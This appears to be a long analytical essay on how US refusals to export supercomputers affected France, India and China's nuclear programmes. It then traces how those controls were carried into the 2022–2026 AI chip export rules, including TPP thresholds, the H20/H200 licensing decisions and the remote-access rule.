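A weapons laboratory can buy a few chips through a reseller, but a country that cannot import a leading supercomputer has to build one if it wants one. France began a national computer programme in the 1960s after the US government refused to let it buy American machines, India did the same in the 1980s, and China replaced the processors that Intel could no longer ship. All three went on developing nuclear weapons, and opponents of export controls often cite them as proof that denial fails.

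### France and the Control Data machines

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and the United States did not want to help it build more. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) told agencies to withhold equipment that would help French warheads or missiles by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". It did not assume that refusals would stop the French programme, so the test in each case is whether they affected timing, quality or costs.

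In 1964 the American company Control Data announced its 6000 series of computers, which interested the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which did both civilian and military nuclear work. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had two pending computer sales to consider. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he said the question was largely whether the "inhibiting effect" on the French programme would justify interfering with trade. He had not decided. In the same letter he urged quick approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, partly because a refusal would cause France only minor technical inconvenience and would look like breaking a 1959 agreement.

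*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) dates Washington's refusal of the computer licence to May 1965, though some accounts put it in 1966. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that allowed the CEA's civilian side to have American supercomputers but still denied them to its weapons division. The civilian side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

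The civilian side therefore waited about two and a half years. It is less clear how well the compromise kept the machines from weapons scientists, because both sides belonged to the same organisation. Amouyal's *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972* (1990) lists the 360/91 among the machines the CEA acquired for civilian and military research. That description covers the CEA's purchases as a whole, so it does not prove that anyone broke the agreement.

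The French government launched its national computer programme, Plan Calcul, in 1966. The American refusal was one reason, and General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, the leading French computer maker, was another. The programme created a new company, CII, but did little to replace the machine that Washington had withheld. Mounier-Kuhn writes that the plan aimed at mid-range business computers, while its proposal for a large scientific machine, the P4, remained very vague. One of CII's computers, the 10070, was of American origin, according to PATSTEC, a French programme that preserves scientific instruments.

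Kuo's *Plan Calcul* (2022) concludes that the plan was meant to establish an industrial business but shrank into a state "arsenal" programme, with the government as funder, entrepreneur and client. In 1976 CII merged with Honeywell-Bull, a company under American control. Most French users had kept buying American computers throughout. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

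### The French hydrogen bomb

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. The other four nuclear powers had all been quicker, and China had taken less than three years. Any serious harm from the computer refusal should show up in this interval.

Pierre Billaud, who directed the French warhead design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, co-wrote the fullest insider account of the French hydrogen bomb, *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008). Billaud and Journé blame the delay on the Defence Ministry, which refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research, and on President de Gaulle, who showed little urgency until he realised that China might get the bomb first. They also say that the scientists lacked the central design idea until the physicist Michel Carayol supplied it in April 1967.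 They count "powerful computers, of U.S. origin" among the advantages the French had over American designers of the late 1940s.

Limeil had an IBM Stretch, the fastest computer in the world in the early 1960s. It was also running an IBM 7094 in August 1967, as a former summer employee recalls in Inria's *My career at CEA*. The Control Data 6600 was about three times as fast as Stretch, so the refusal put the weapons scientists at some disadvantage, but they still had a good machine.

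Computing time was scarce enough to cause a quarrel. In June 1965, a month after the refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all the centre's computing power to develop a new simulation program. Billaud thought the scientists needed a concept, not a better program, and removed him. With a 6600, they might have pursued both. Carayol's idea grew out of an unexpected effect that an engineer had noticed in computed results, but nobody can say whether a faster machine would have led to it sooner.

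Billaud's account takes the scientists' side against the politicians, and he lost his post in 1966 under pressure from de Gaulle's government. But he could have blamed the delay on the lack of an American computer, and he instead described the program's computers as a strength. China's success in June 1967, without American supercomputers, also suggests that computing did not cause France's delay.

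### The refusal that outlived its policy

President Nixon secretly reversed the American policy in February 1970 and began to help the French missile programme. The French said this saved them "time and money", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, who had earlier run Plan Calcul, asked for American comments on the trigger of a French warhead.

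The computer restriction stayed in force despite all this because hardly anyone had told the licensing officials about the change. In 1974 the government was still advising IBM not to pursue French interest in a computer for weapons work. Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, let the French know that he would favour a request for a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, and they ordered one. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained to him in 1975 that the licence had stalled because the officials' only guidance was the 1964 memorandum and the Fowler-Debré arrangement, both of which forbade the sale.

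Some officials wanted to sell the computer only if France signed the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought this was hopeless because one computer did not give Washington that much leverage. They also saw little basis for Fowler's claim in the 1960s that the treaty prohibited such exports.

In the May 1976 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger recommended approving the sale of the 7600 computer to France. He expected it to be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them underground. If Washington refused, he wrote, the French would have to do without it or try to combine several less advanced American computers they already owned, an early description of clustering. He wrote that a refusal would not stop them from developing their nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat".

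That clause is the closest the French record comes to an official link between withholding a computer and slowing a weapon's development. It is only a forecast, and Kissinger was arguing for the sale, so he had reason to make the effect sound small. By 1980–81, the weapons division had both a French Iris 80, one of Plan Calcul's larger machines, and Control Data supercomputers, according to a memoir published by LESIA, a French astronomy laboratory. Its author did his military service at the division in those years.

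France eventually built supercomputers for its weapons scientists, but long after the embargo. It stopped nuclear testing in 1996, and CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) credits simulation with making possible the new warheads for both arms of the French nuclear force. François Geleznikoff, the head of CEA's weapons division, told Scientific Computing World (*French nuclear weapons blast European supercomputing towards exascale*) that he and his colleagues wanted a "sovereign" supply of machines from the French company Atos, which had bought Bull. The larger part of the resulting computer, Tera 1000, used Intel Xeon Phi processors, the family that Washington had refused China in 2014.

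### India and PARAM

In the late 1980s the United States let India buy one Cray, a single-processor X-MP, for weather forecasting in New Delhi, with safeguards. It held back a more powerful machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. U.S. officials disagreed over that sale and others until 1990.

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune and gave it three years and about 300 million rupees, or some $20 million. The centre unveiled its PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991, roughly four years after the first serious dispute over the Cray.

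India built its PARAM supercomputers with imported processors. The PARAM 8000 linked 64 transputers, British processors designed for parallel work, each of which could do about 1.5 million floating-point operations a second. Together they could reach roughly 100 megaflops, less than half the peak of one Cray X-MP processor, and a program had to divide well among all 64 to approach that. A later model, the PARAM 8600, reached about 5 gigaflops by adding Intel i860 chips. The PARAM 10000, in 1998, used Sun Microsystems processors and reached about 100 gigaflops.

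Trade advocates overstated PARAM's success when they claimed that the refusal had created a competitor for Cray. India sold a few machines abroad but never took a significant share of the world market. Supporters of controls saw the four-year delay as the purpose of the refusal, and they were right that India had lost time. However, their argument assumed that India's weapons scientists would have used the Cray or learned from those who did, which nobody has shown.

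India's weapons scientists worked at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Bombay, which began building its own parallel computers, called Anupam, in 1991, also with i860 chips. Anupam was therefore a more obvious choice for a bomb designer than India's best-known substitute for an imported supercomputer. Public records don't show what weapons calculations, if any, ran on either family of machines.

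The timing of India's nuclear tests does not suggest that it was waiting for a computer. India prepared to test in late 1995 but stopped after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington objected. It tested in May 1998, two months after a new government took office. The government then announced that it expected the results to help its scientists develop a sound capability for computer simulation.

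### China's own processors

The Cox committee reported in 1999 that China had practically no supercomputer industry of its own, and the Tianhe machines that later became the world's fastest still ran on American processors. The United States refused Intel an export licence and, in 2015, added the Tianhe centres to its Entity List, which tested what China could do without those processors.

Of the three cases, the delay is clearest for the Tianhe-2 upgrade, because China had announced what it would build and when. It planned to use new Intel parts to raise the machine's theoretical peak to about 110 petaflops in 2015. Instead, NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the 48,000 Xeon Phi chips. The rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, kept its existing Intel Xeon processors. It entered the Top500 list in June 2018 with a theoretical peak of 100.7 petaflops and a benchmark speed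 of 61.4 petaflops. China got nearly the computer it had planned, about two to three years late.

Another Chinese group's machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, became the world's fastest computer in June 2016, at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of the original Tianhe-2. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors, each with 260 cores. The work behind it began before the American listing, although news reports often presented the machine as China's answer to that listing. The listing came only 16 months before TaihuLight took the top spot, too short a time to design a processor and build a machine of that size around it. Sunway designers had already built a smaller supercomputer, BlueLight, with their own chips in 2011. The American action probably did strengthen the case for spending on Chinese processors.

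TaihuLight was limited as a substitute because its memory was small and slow relative to its processing power. On a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data, it reached less than 0.5 per cent of its peak speed, and in 2016 the older Tianhe-2 beat it. Physical simulations with irregular data behave more like this benchmark than like the one used for the Top500 ranking. However, TaihuLight used less electricity than Tianhe-2. The machine was not wholly Chinese, because the American-Israeli company Mellanox supplied chips for its network.

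The National Security Agency and the Energy Department brought some 60 experts together in September 2016 to discuss China's TaihuLight supercomputer, and The Washington Times (2017) obtained their report. The experts warned that losing the lead in supercomputing could "significantly reduce the U.S. nuclear deterrence" and that the United States might misjudge a Chinese weapon designed on better computers. They did not identify any weapon that China had built sooner because of TaihuLight. They recommended a surge in American spending on supercomputers. Two-thirds of the experts worked for the government, which would be buying the machines.

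China's next step was exascale, or 1,000 petaflops. By 2021 two Chinese machines had reportedly passed that mark, a year before the first American exascale machine, Frontier, appeared on the Top500 list.

| Machine | Date | Speed (petaflops) | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | 2.6 | Intel and Nvidia |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 33.9 | Intel |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 93 | Chinese SW26010 |
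| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | 61.4 | Intel, with Chinese Matrix-2000 |
| Sunway OceanLight | 2021 | about 1,000 | Chinese SW26010-Pro |
| Tianhe-3 | 2021 | about 1,300 | Chinese Phytium and Matrix |

The last two speeds are less certain because China did not submit either machine to the list. But there is good evidence that OceanLight exists and is very fast. Chinese scientists published work done on it, and one team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award for supercomputer applications. Largely because of Chinese secrecy, the highest-ranked Chinese computer on the list was still TaihuLight as late as November 2025.

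Not all Chinese-designed processors were made in China. TSMC in Taiwan made chips for Phytium, which designed processors for the Tianhe line, until the United States listed Phytium in April 2021 and TSMC stopped taking its orders. OceanLight's designers have not named their manufacturer, but outside analysts generally think it was SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, using a process several years behind TSMC's best. OceanLight's processor, the SW26010-Pro, peaks at about 14 teraflops, while each accelerator in Frontier peaks at about 48. OceanLight therefore needed more than 100,000 processors to reach exascale, while Frontier needed fewer than 40,000 accelerators.

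SMIC itself depends on foreign suppliers. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so it has had to make smaller circuits with older equipment, which costs more and produces more faulty chips. American controls on factories and tools thus restrict China's ability to make processors as well as buy them, and they also affect the Chinese AI chips that compete for the same production lines. Chinese centres still want foreign hardware. Even the Jinan centre, the home of BlueLight, was buying Nvidia products in 2026.

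### Delay, cost and quality

None of the three countries went long without a fast computer. The refusals had smaller effects, which varied by country.

| | France | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington withheld | Control Data machines | A second, faster Cray | Intel processors for Tianhe-2 |
| What the country used instead | Older American machines | PARAM and Anupam, with imported chips | Chinese-designed processors |
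| Delay | 2½ years for civilians, about ten or more for the weapons division | About four years | Two to three years |
| Extra cost or lower quality | A costly computer industry that built no equivalent | Less speed, harder programming | Weaker memory, more chips for the same speed |
| Weapons programme | Hydrogen bomb in 1968 | Tests in 1998 | A much larger arsenal |

The table shows delays in computing, which delayed weapons only if weapons scientists were waiting for a computer. There is no good evidence that they were in any of these cases. France was short of money in the mid-1960s and lacked a key design idea. India needed a political decision. China had roughly 600 warheads by 2025, about twice as many as in the late 2010s, but the number depends mainly on plutonium, missiles and the willingness to pay for them.

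Extra cost is the most certain effect of the controls and the hardest to value. A government that designs its own processors uses money and engineers it could have used elsewhere, but it also gains an industry. Judged by the industry it produced, France's Plan Calcul was a poor investment. China's spending looks much better, since its chip designers now have customers well beyond the weapons laboratories.

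Lower quality, such as slow memory or awkward software, could matter more to a weapons designer than a late delivery. This effect is plausible, but nobody outside the laboratories has measured it.

### The missing comparison

No one can know for certain how French weapons work in the 1960s would have gone if Limeil had had a Control Data 6600. Laboratory records could give historians partial evidence, such as a study that designers postponed for lack of computer time or a warhead that entered service late because a calculation had not finished, but those records are mostly secret. The French case is the best documented, and even there American help with missiles from 1970 makes it hard to isolate the effect of the computer restriction.

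The direct evidence that a shortage of computing power has ever delayed a weapon comes from the first American hydrogen bomb, where it was one cause of the delay. But the Americans were working out the physics for the first time, and no exporter had refused them computers. For the countries that Washington did refuse, the claim that a shortage delayed their weapons rests on predictions such as Kissinger's.

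Looking only at France, India and China also biases the answer, because countries that built something are better remembered than those that gave up, or that expected a refusal and never applied. All three have large scientific establishments and a strong wish for independence, so they might well have built computers even if the United States had sold them everything they asked for. France, for example, had a reason to start Plan Calcul as soon as General Electric took over Bull.

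The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* argues more simply that India, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb quickly without being supercomputing powers. Like Worlton's objection, this argument is strong for first bombs but has little bearing on more advanced warheads.

The Soviet Union is harder for supporters of controls to explain, because it had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world despite four decades of CoCom restrictions on its access to Western technology. Johnston cites a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which found in 1991 that Russian industry could not yet make the equivalent of Intel's 386, then a common desktop processor. The Soviet Union carried out more than 700 nuclear tests and France about 200, which gave both a substitute for faster computers. Withholding computers gave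 a target government one more reason to test. Kissinger raised a similar concern in 1976, when he warned that refusing France the 7600 might reverse its move from atmospheric to underground testing.

Since 1996 the established nuclear powers have not had nuclear testing as a substitute for simulation, so denying them computers should hinder their weapons work more than it did in the 1960s. The only large case that tests this is China after 2015, and by then China already had Tianhe-2 and the results of 45 nuclear explosions.

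## How the AI chip rules reuse the supercomputer controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a single rule on AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. The rule began broad American controls on AI chips and tightened the supercomputer controls, whose speed limits the government had been raising since the early 1990s. The government again cited nuclear weapons as one of its reasons.

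### One rule for chips and supercomputers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. China's Tianhe-2A, with a theoretical peak of 100.7 petaflops, just meets the speed threshold.

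The 2022 definition partly replaces the 2006 formula's test of network type with a limit on volume. The 2006 formula counted a cluster on an ordinary network as only one of its nodes. The 2022 definition adds up all the computing in the hall, whatever the network, so it covers clusters that the government had stopped trying to control. The volume limit presumably excludes data centres whose computers reach the same total speed but fill several buildings.

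An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a covered item will go into a supercomputer in China or be used to design, install or repair one. There are no licence exceptions. Officials normally refuse applications unless the user in China is a company from the United States or a close ally. The bureau expected this part of the rule to add about five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new limits on chips.

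The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to plan military operations, monitor its citizens, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. As evidence of nuclear use, it repeated its 2015 statement about the Tianhe machines. It added that the "types of computing facilities" at the listed Chinese bodies served nuclear weapons design, among other military purposes. This could mean that these centres did such work or only that computers like theirs can do it, and the bureau published no new facts showing which. Its legal ground for controlling the chips was "regional stability", which is broader than nuclear nonproliferation.

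The rule also added restrictions for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including all seven listed supercomputing centres, along with NUDT, Sugon, Phytium and several makers of surveillance software. Supplying them with anything covered by American export rules already required a licence. The bureau now extended that coverage to more goods made abroad, using a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule treats a foreign-made item as American for export purposes if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment is a product of that technology. The bureau explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so ordinary controls would miss them.

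In 1984 the United States needed Japan's agreement to keep a buyer from getting a foreign supercomputer. The foreign direct product rule later let it forbid such sales on its own, as long as foreign chipmakers depended on American tools and were unwilling to lose them.

The 28 did not include CAEP, the nuclear weapons academy, or any of its ten listed affiliates, even though nuclear weapons were a stated reason for the rule. The omission had less practical effect than it seems, because the rule's limits on the fastest chips applied to every buyer in China. But CAEP could still order some slower foreign-made chips that NUDT could not.

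The 1996 rules let civilian buyers in China get faster computers than military buyers could. The 2022 rule dropped this distinction. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which combines civilian and military research, made it harder to tell what a product was for. Exporters therefore no longer had to judge whether a Chinese institute did weapons work before selling it a fast chip, a judgment that Silicon Graphics got wrong in 1996. But the restrictions now also covered hospitals, universities and online shops.

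### Total processing performance

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed an export licence only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform, in trillions a second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

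The second condition was easy to avoid. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia sold a version called the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes a second, and later a similar version of its newer H100. A buyer of a 1990s server could have avoided a licence in a similar way by ordering it with a few slots empty, but the A800 was designed by the manufacturer and its reduction was permanent.

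In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the formula, and the condition about links disappeared. The new measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add operations, in trillions a second) × (length of the operation in bits)

The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers already count it that way when they advertise a chip's speed in teraflops, so an exporter only has to multiply the advertised figure by the number of bits. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

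Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit of 4,800. It rates the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule, at 148 teraflops, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the limit. Both chips perform twice as many operations at 8 bits, so using the 8-bit figures hardly changes their scores.

The 2023 rule has a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip designed for data centres needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. If a manufacturer split the H100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could connect the four again. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still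 be 19.4 and it would need a licence.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | Performance density | 64-bit speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 19.5 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 67 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 1 |

Exporters can sometimes sell a class of somewhat weaker chips to China after giving the bureau 25 days' notice. This licence exception closely resembles the ten days' notice that Congress required for computers in 1997. A data-centre chip falls into this class if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for the first test and its density is 0.3 too low for the second, so at first Nvidia could sell it without a licence or notice.

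TPP gives high scores to chips that are fast at the arithmetic AI needs. AI programs mostly multiply large tables of numbers and can tolerate rounding, so they use 16 bits or fewer per number. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits, the only length that the 2006 measure, APP, counted. The H100 performs almost 15 times as many 16-bit operations as 64-bit ones, and TPP gives each 16-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one. If TPP counted only 64-bit operations, the H100 would score 67 × 64 = 4,288, below the limit of 4,800.

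The H20 is an even clearer example of the difference, with a 64-bit speed of about 1 teraflop. Weighted as a non-vector processor, it would have an APP of 0.3 WT, less than half the limit the government set for whole computers in 2006. OceanLight's Chinese processor, at about 14 teraflops, would have a TPP of only about 900 based on its 64-bit speed, yet a weapons designer might well prefer it to an H20 for simulating an explosion.

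The chip limits are therefore a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for nuclear simulation, although the bureau gave such simulation as one reason for them. The supercomputer control is better suited to restricting nuclear simulation because its definition of a supercomputer still includes 64-bit speed.

TPP shares a weakness with the older measures because it leaves out memory. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes a second between its memory and its processor, while a standard H100 moves 3.35. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished AI model for its users, because the chip then spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. The H20 is much slower than the H100 for training a model but competitive for running one.

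### Countries and headquarters

The 2022 limits applied to China, and from early 2023 to Macau. The 2023 rule extended them to several dozen countries in two main groups. Officials would normally refuse a licence to export the fastest chips to Macau or the countries under an American arms embargo. There were 22 of these countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Officials would normally grant a licence for the second group, which included much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The licence requirement for this group was meant to let officials see large orders from places where chips might be passed on to China.

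The 2023 rule also introduced a test based on headquarters. A company needs a licence to sell controlled chips to a firm whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is treated much like its parent in Beijing. The computer tiers of the 1990s had depended only on where a machine was going. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently thought that some sellers had missed the change. On 31 May 2026 it reminded them, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had existed since November 2023.

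The most direct revival of the 1996 tiers came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies could have had the chips with few restrictions.
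- Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national quotas. The basic quota was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau would still have faced refusal.

The 1996 tiers limited the speed of each computer but not the number a country could buy and link. A national quota on total computing power handles this clustering better, because splitting an order into smaller machines does not change the total. The quota also restricts friendly countries that have done nothing wrong, and several protested.

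The rule would also have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In 2000, GAO had recorded a similar idea for military software.

The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied until the bureau removed most of it, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

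### Old tools and their successors

Nearly every tool in the supercomputer controls has a counterpart in the AI chip rules.

| Tool | Supercomputer controls | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | MTOPS, then weighted teraflops, for a whole machine | TPP and performance density, for each chip |
| Country tiers | Four tiers from 1996 | Three in the diffusion rule, never enforced; now country groups, plus five named countries |
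| Named buyers | Entity List from 1997 | The same list, with more foreign-made items covered for 28 Chinese bodies |
| End-use checks | Buyers' written statements and visits after delivery | Vetted data centres, and duties on buyers to screen their own customers |
| Attainable configuration | Proposed in 1998, but exporters went on rating machines as shipped | Chips rated at their highest speed; linked data centres counted together |
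| Advance notice | Ten days, from 1997 | 25 days, for some weaker chips |
| Other suppliers | Agreements with Japan, CoCom and Wassenaar members | Direct American control of foreign chips made with American technology |

Rating by attainable configuration is the only idea in the table that officials studied but did not adopt in the 1990s. The 2022 rule applied it by covering chips that have fast links "or are programmable to have" them. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the controls by using software to switch off part of a link if the buyer could switch it back on. The rule also required exporters to assume the highest speed listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

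End-use checks changed more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres. Officials examine a data centre once, in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate licence for each order. This uses inspectors' time better than the visits to single machines that the 1997 law required. But a data centre has many customers, who can change every week, so the government depends on the operator to know who they are.

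### The H20 and H200 decisions

The rules made the H20 legal to sell in China without a licence, but the US government changed its mind about the chip twice in 2025 and then allowed a much faster one:

- **April 2025:** The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to ship the H20 to China. Nvidia reports to investors that the stated reason is the risk that the chips will end up in a supercomputer there.
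- **July 2025:** Nvidia announces that the government has promised to grant licences.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government.
- **January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security changes its policy for reviewing licences.

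The first step resembled Commerce's notice to Intel in August 2014. The supercomputer argument depends on the definition's 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops. About 4,500 H20s would reach it, and a large Chinese technology company could easily order that many. Reaching the 64-bit threshold of 100 petaflops would take about 100,000 H20s.

The payments to the government have no precedent in the supercomputer controls. Clinton's officials argued about whether a sale was safe, but nobody proposed that giving the government a share of the price would make it safer.

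In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved officials from normally refusing licences for chips of the H200's class to judging each application on its merits. The class covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second limit brings memory into the rules. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so it is far above the licensing threshold of 4,800 and still needs a licence. Unlike in the 1990s, the government kept the threshold and changed how officials treat applications, which lets them see every sale and makes the policy easy to reverse.

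The Federal Register text sets conditions for approval:

- The sale must not delay deliveries to American customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before export.

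The cap of one half is generous. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would total about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the basic quota that the diffusion rule would have given a country such as India through 2027. The cap also rises with American demand, which is unrelated to how much computing a Chinese laboratory could misuse.

Testing each shipment can confirm that it contains the chips on the invoice, but it does not help enforce the condition about remote users. That condition relies on the Chinese buyer to police its own customers, much as Commerce's 1998 draft rules relied on supercomputer buyers to report on themselves.

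### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the chip limits by renting chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and using them over the internet. The Cox committee had thought in 1999 that the export rules generally covered foreigners' remote use of the weapons laboratories' computers. But according to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The opinion made sense when few people rented computing capacity useful to a weapons designer, but by the 2020s it left a large gap in the controls.

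The bureau narrowed that gap with an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the main provision works:

1. The exporter asks whether the chips will go to a data centre that serves companies with a head office or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.
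2. If so, it finds out how much computing those companies will have there. The limit is 12 million TPP.
3. If it knows that the total will exceed the limit, it needs a licence, wherever in the world the data centre is.

By the figures above, 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 5,070 H20s. The 758 H100s would have a 64-bit speed of about 51 petaflops, half the speed the 2022 definition of a supercomputer requires. Leading AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of such chips or more, so the limit is low enough to affect any serious attempt to train a competing model on rented chips, but high enough not to affect smaller customers.

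If an operator connects several data centres so that they share work and data as one system, the rule counts their computing together, so the operator cannot split one Chinese customer's order among linked sites to stay below 12 million. It could still split the order among unconnected sites, but the customer would then have trouble training one large model across them.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, that change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Such a change leaves even less trace than the resales of the 1990s because nothing crosses a border.

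The rule has two large exemptions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that one covers recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show users of online shops and social media. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a model, so the exemption depends on what the operator and its customer report.

The second main provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. American-headquartered companies that operate there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for the wider country groups. Its treatment of the five countries is roughly that of the diffusion rule's middle tier, without the quotas.

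The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, as Stan had written it would. The Associated Press had reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), 15 November, and filed the text for public inspection the next day. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this period is for existing data centre services, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, applies it to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Goods already on their way have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days. The public can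 comment until 19 January 2027.

The bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for the agency that runs the export regulations. The bureau did not mention nuclear weapons in the announcement. According to the passage Johnson quotes from the rule, the aim is to ensure that companies from countries of concern cannot train advanced "super intelligence" models, the government's new term for AI. The main concern had shifted from what a Chinese laboratory might calculate with the chips, including nuclear explosions, as the bureau described it in 2022, to the AI model itself by 2026.

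### Smuggling and enforcement

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned the week before the rule's release, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it also rented out computing in South-East Asia to Chinese companies. Commerce moved to list Megaspeed a week after releasing the rule.

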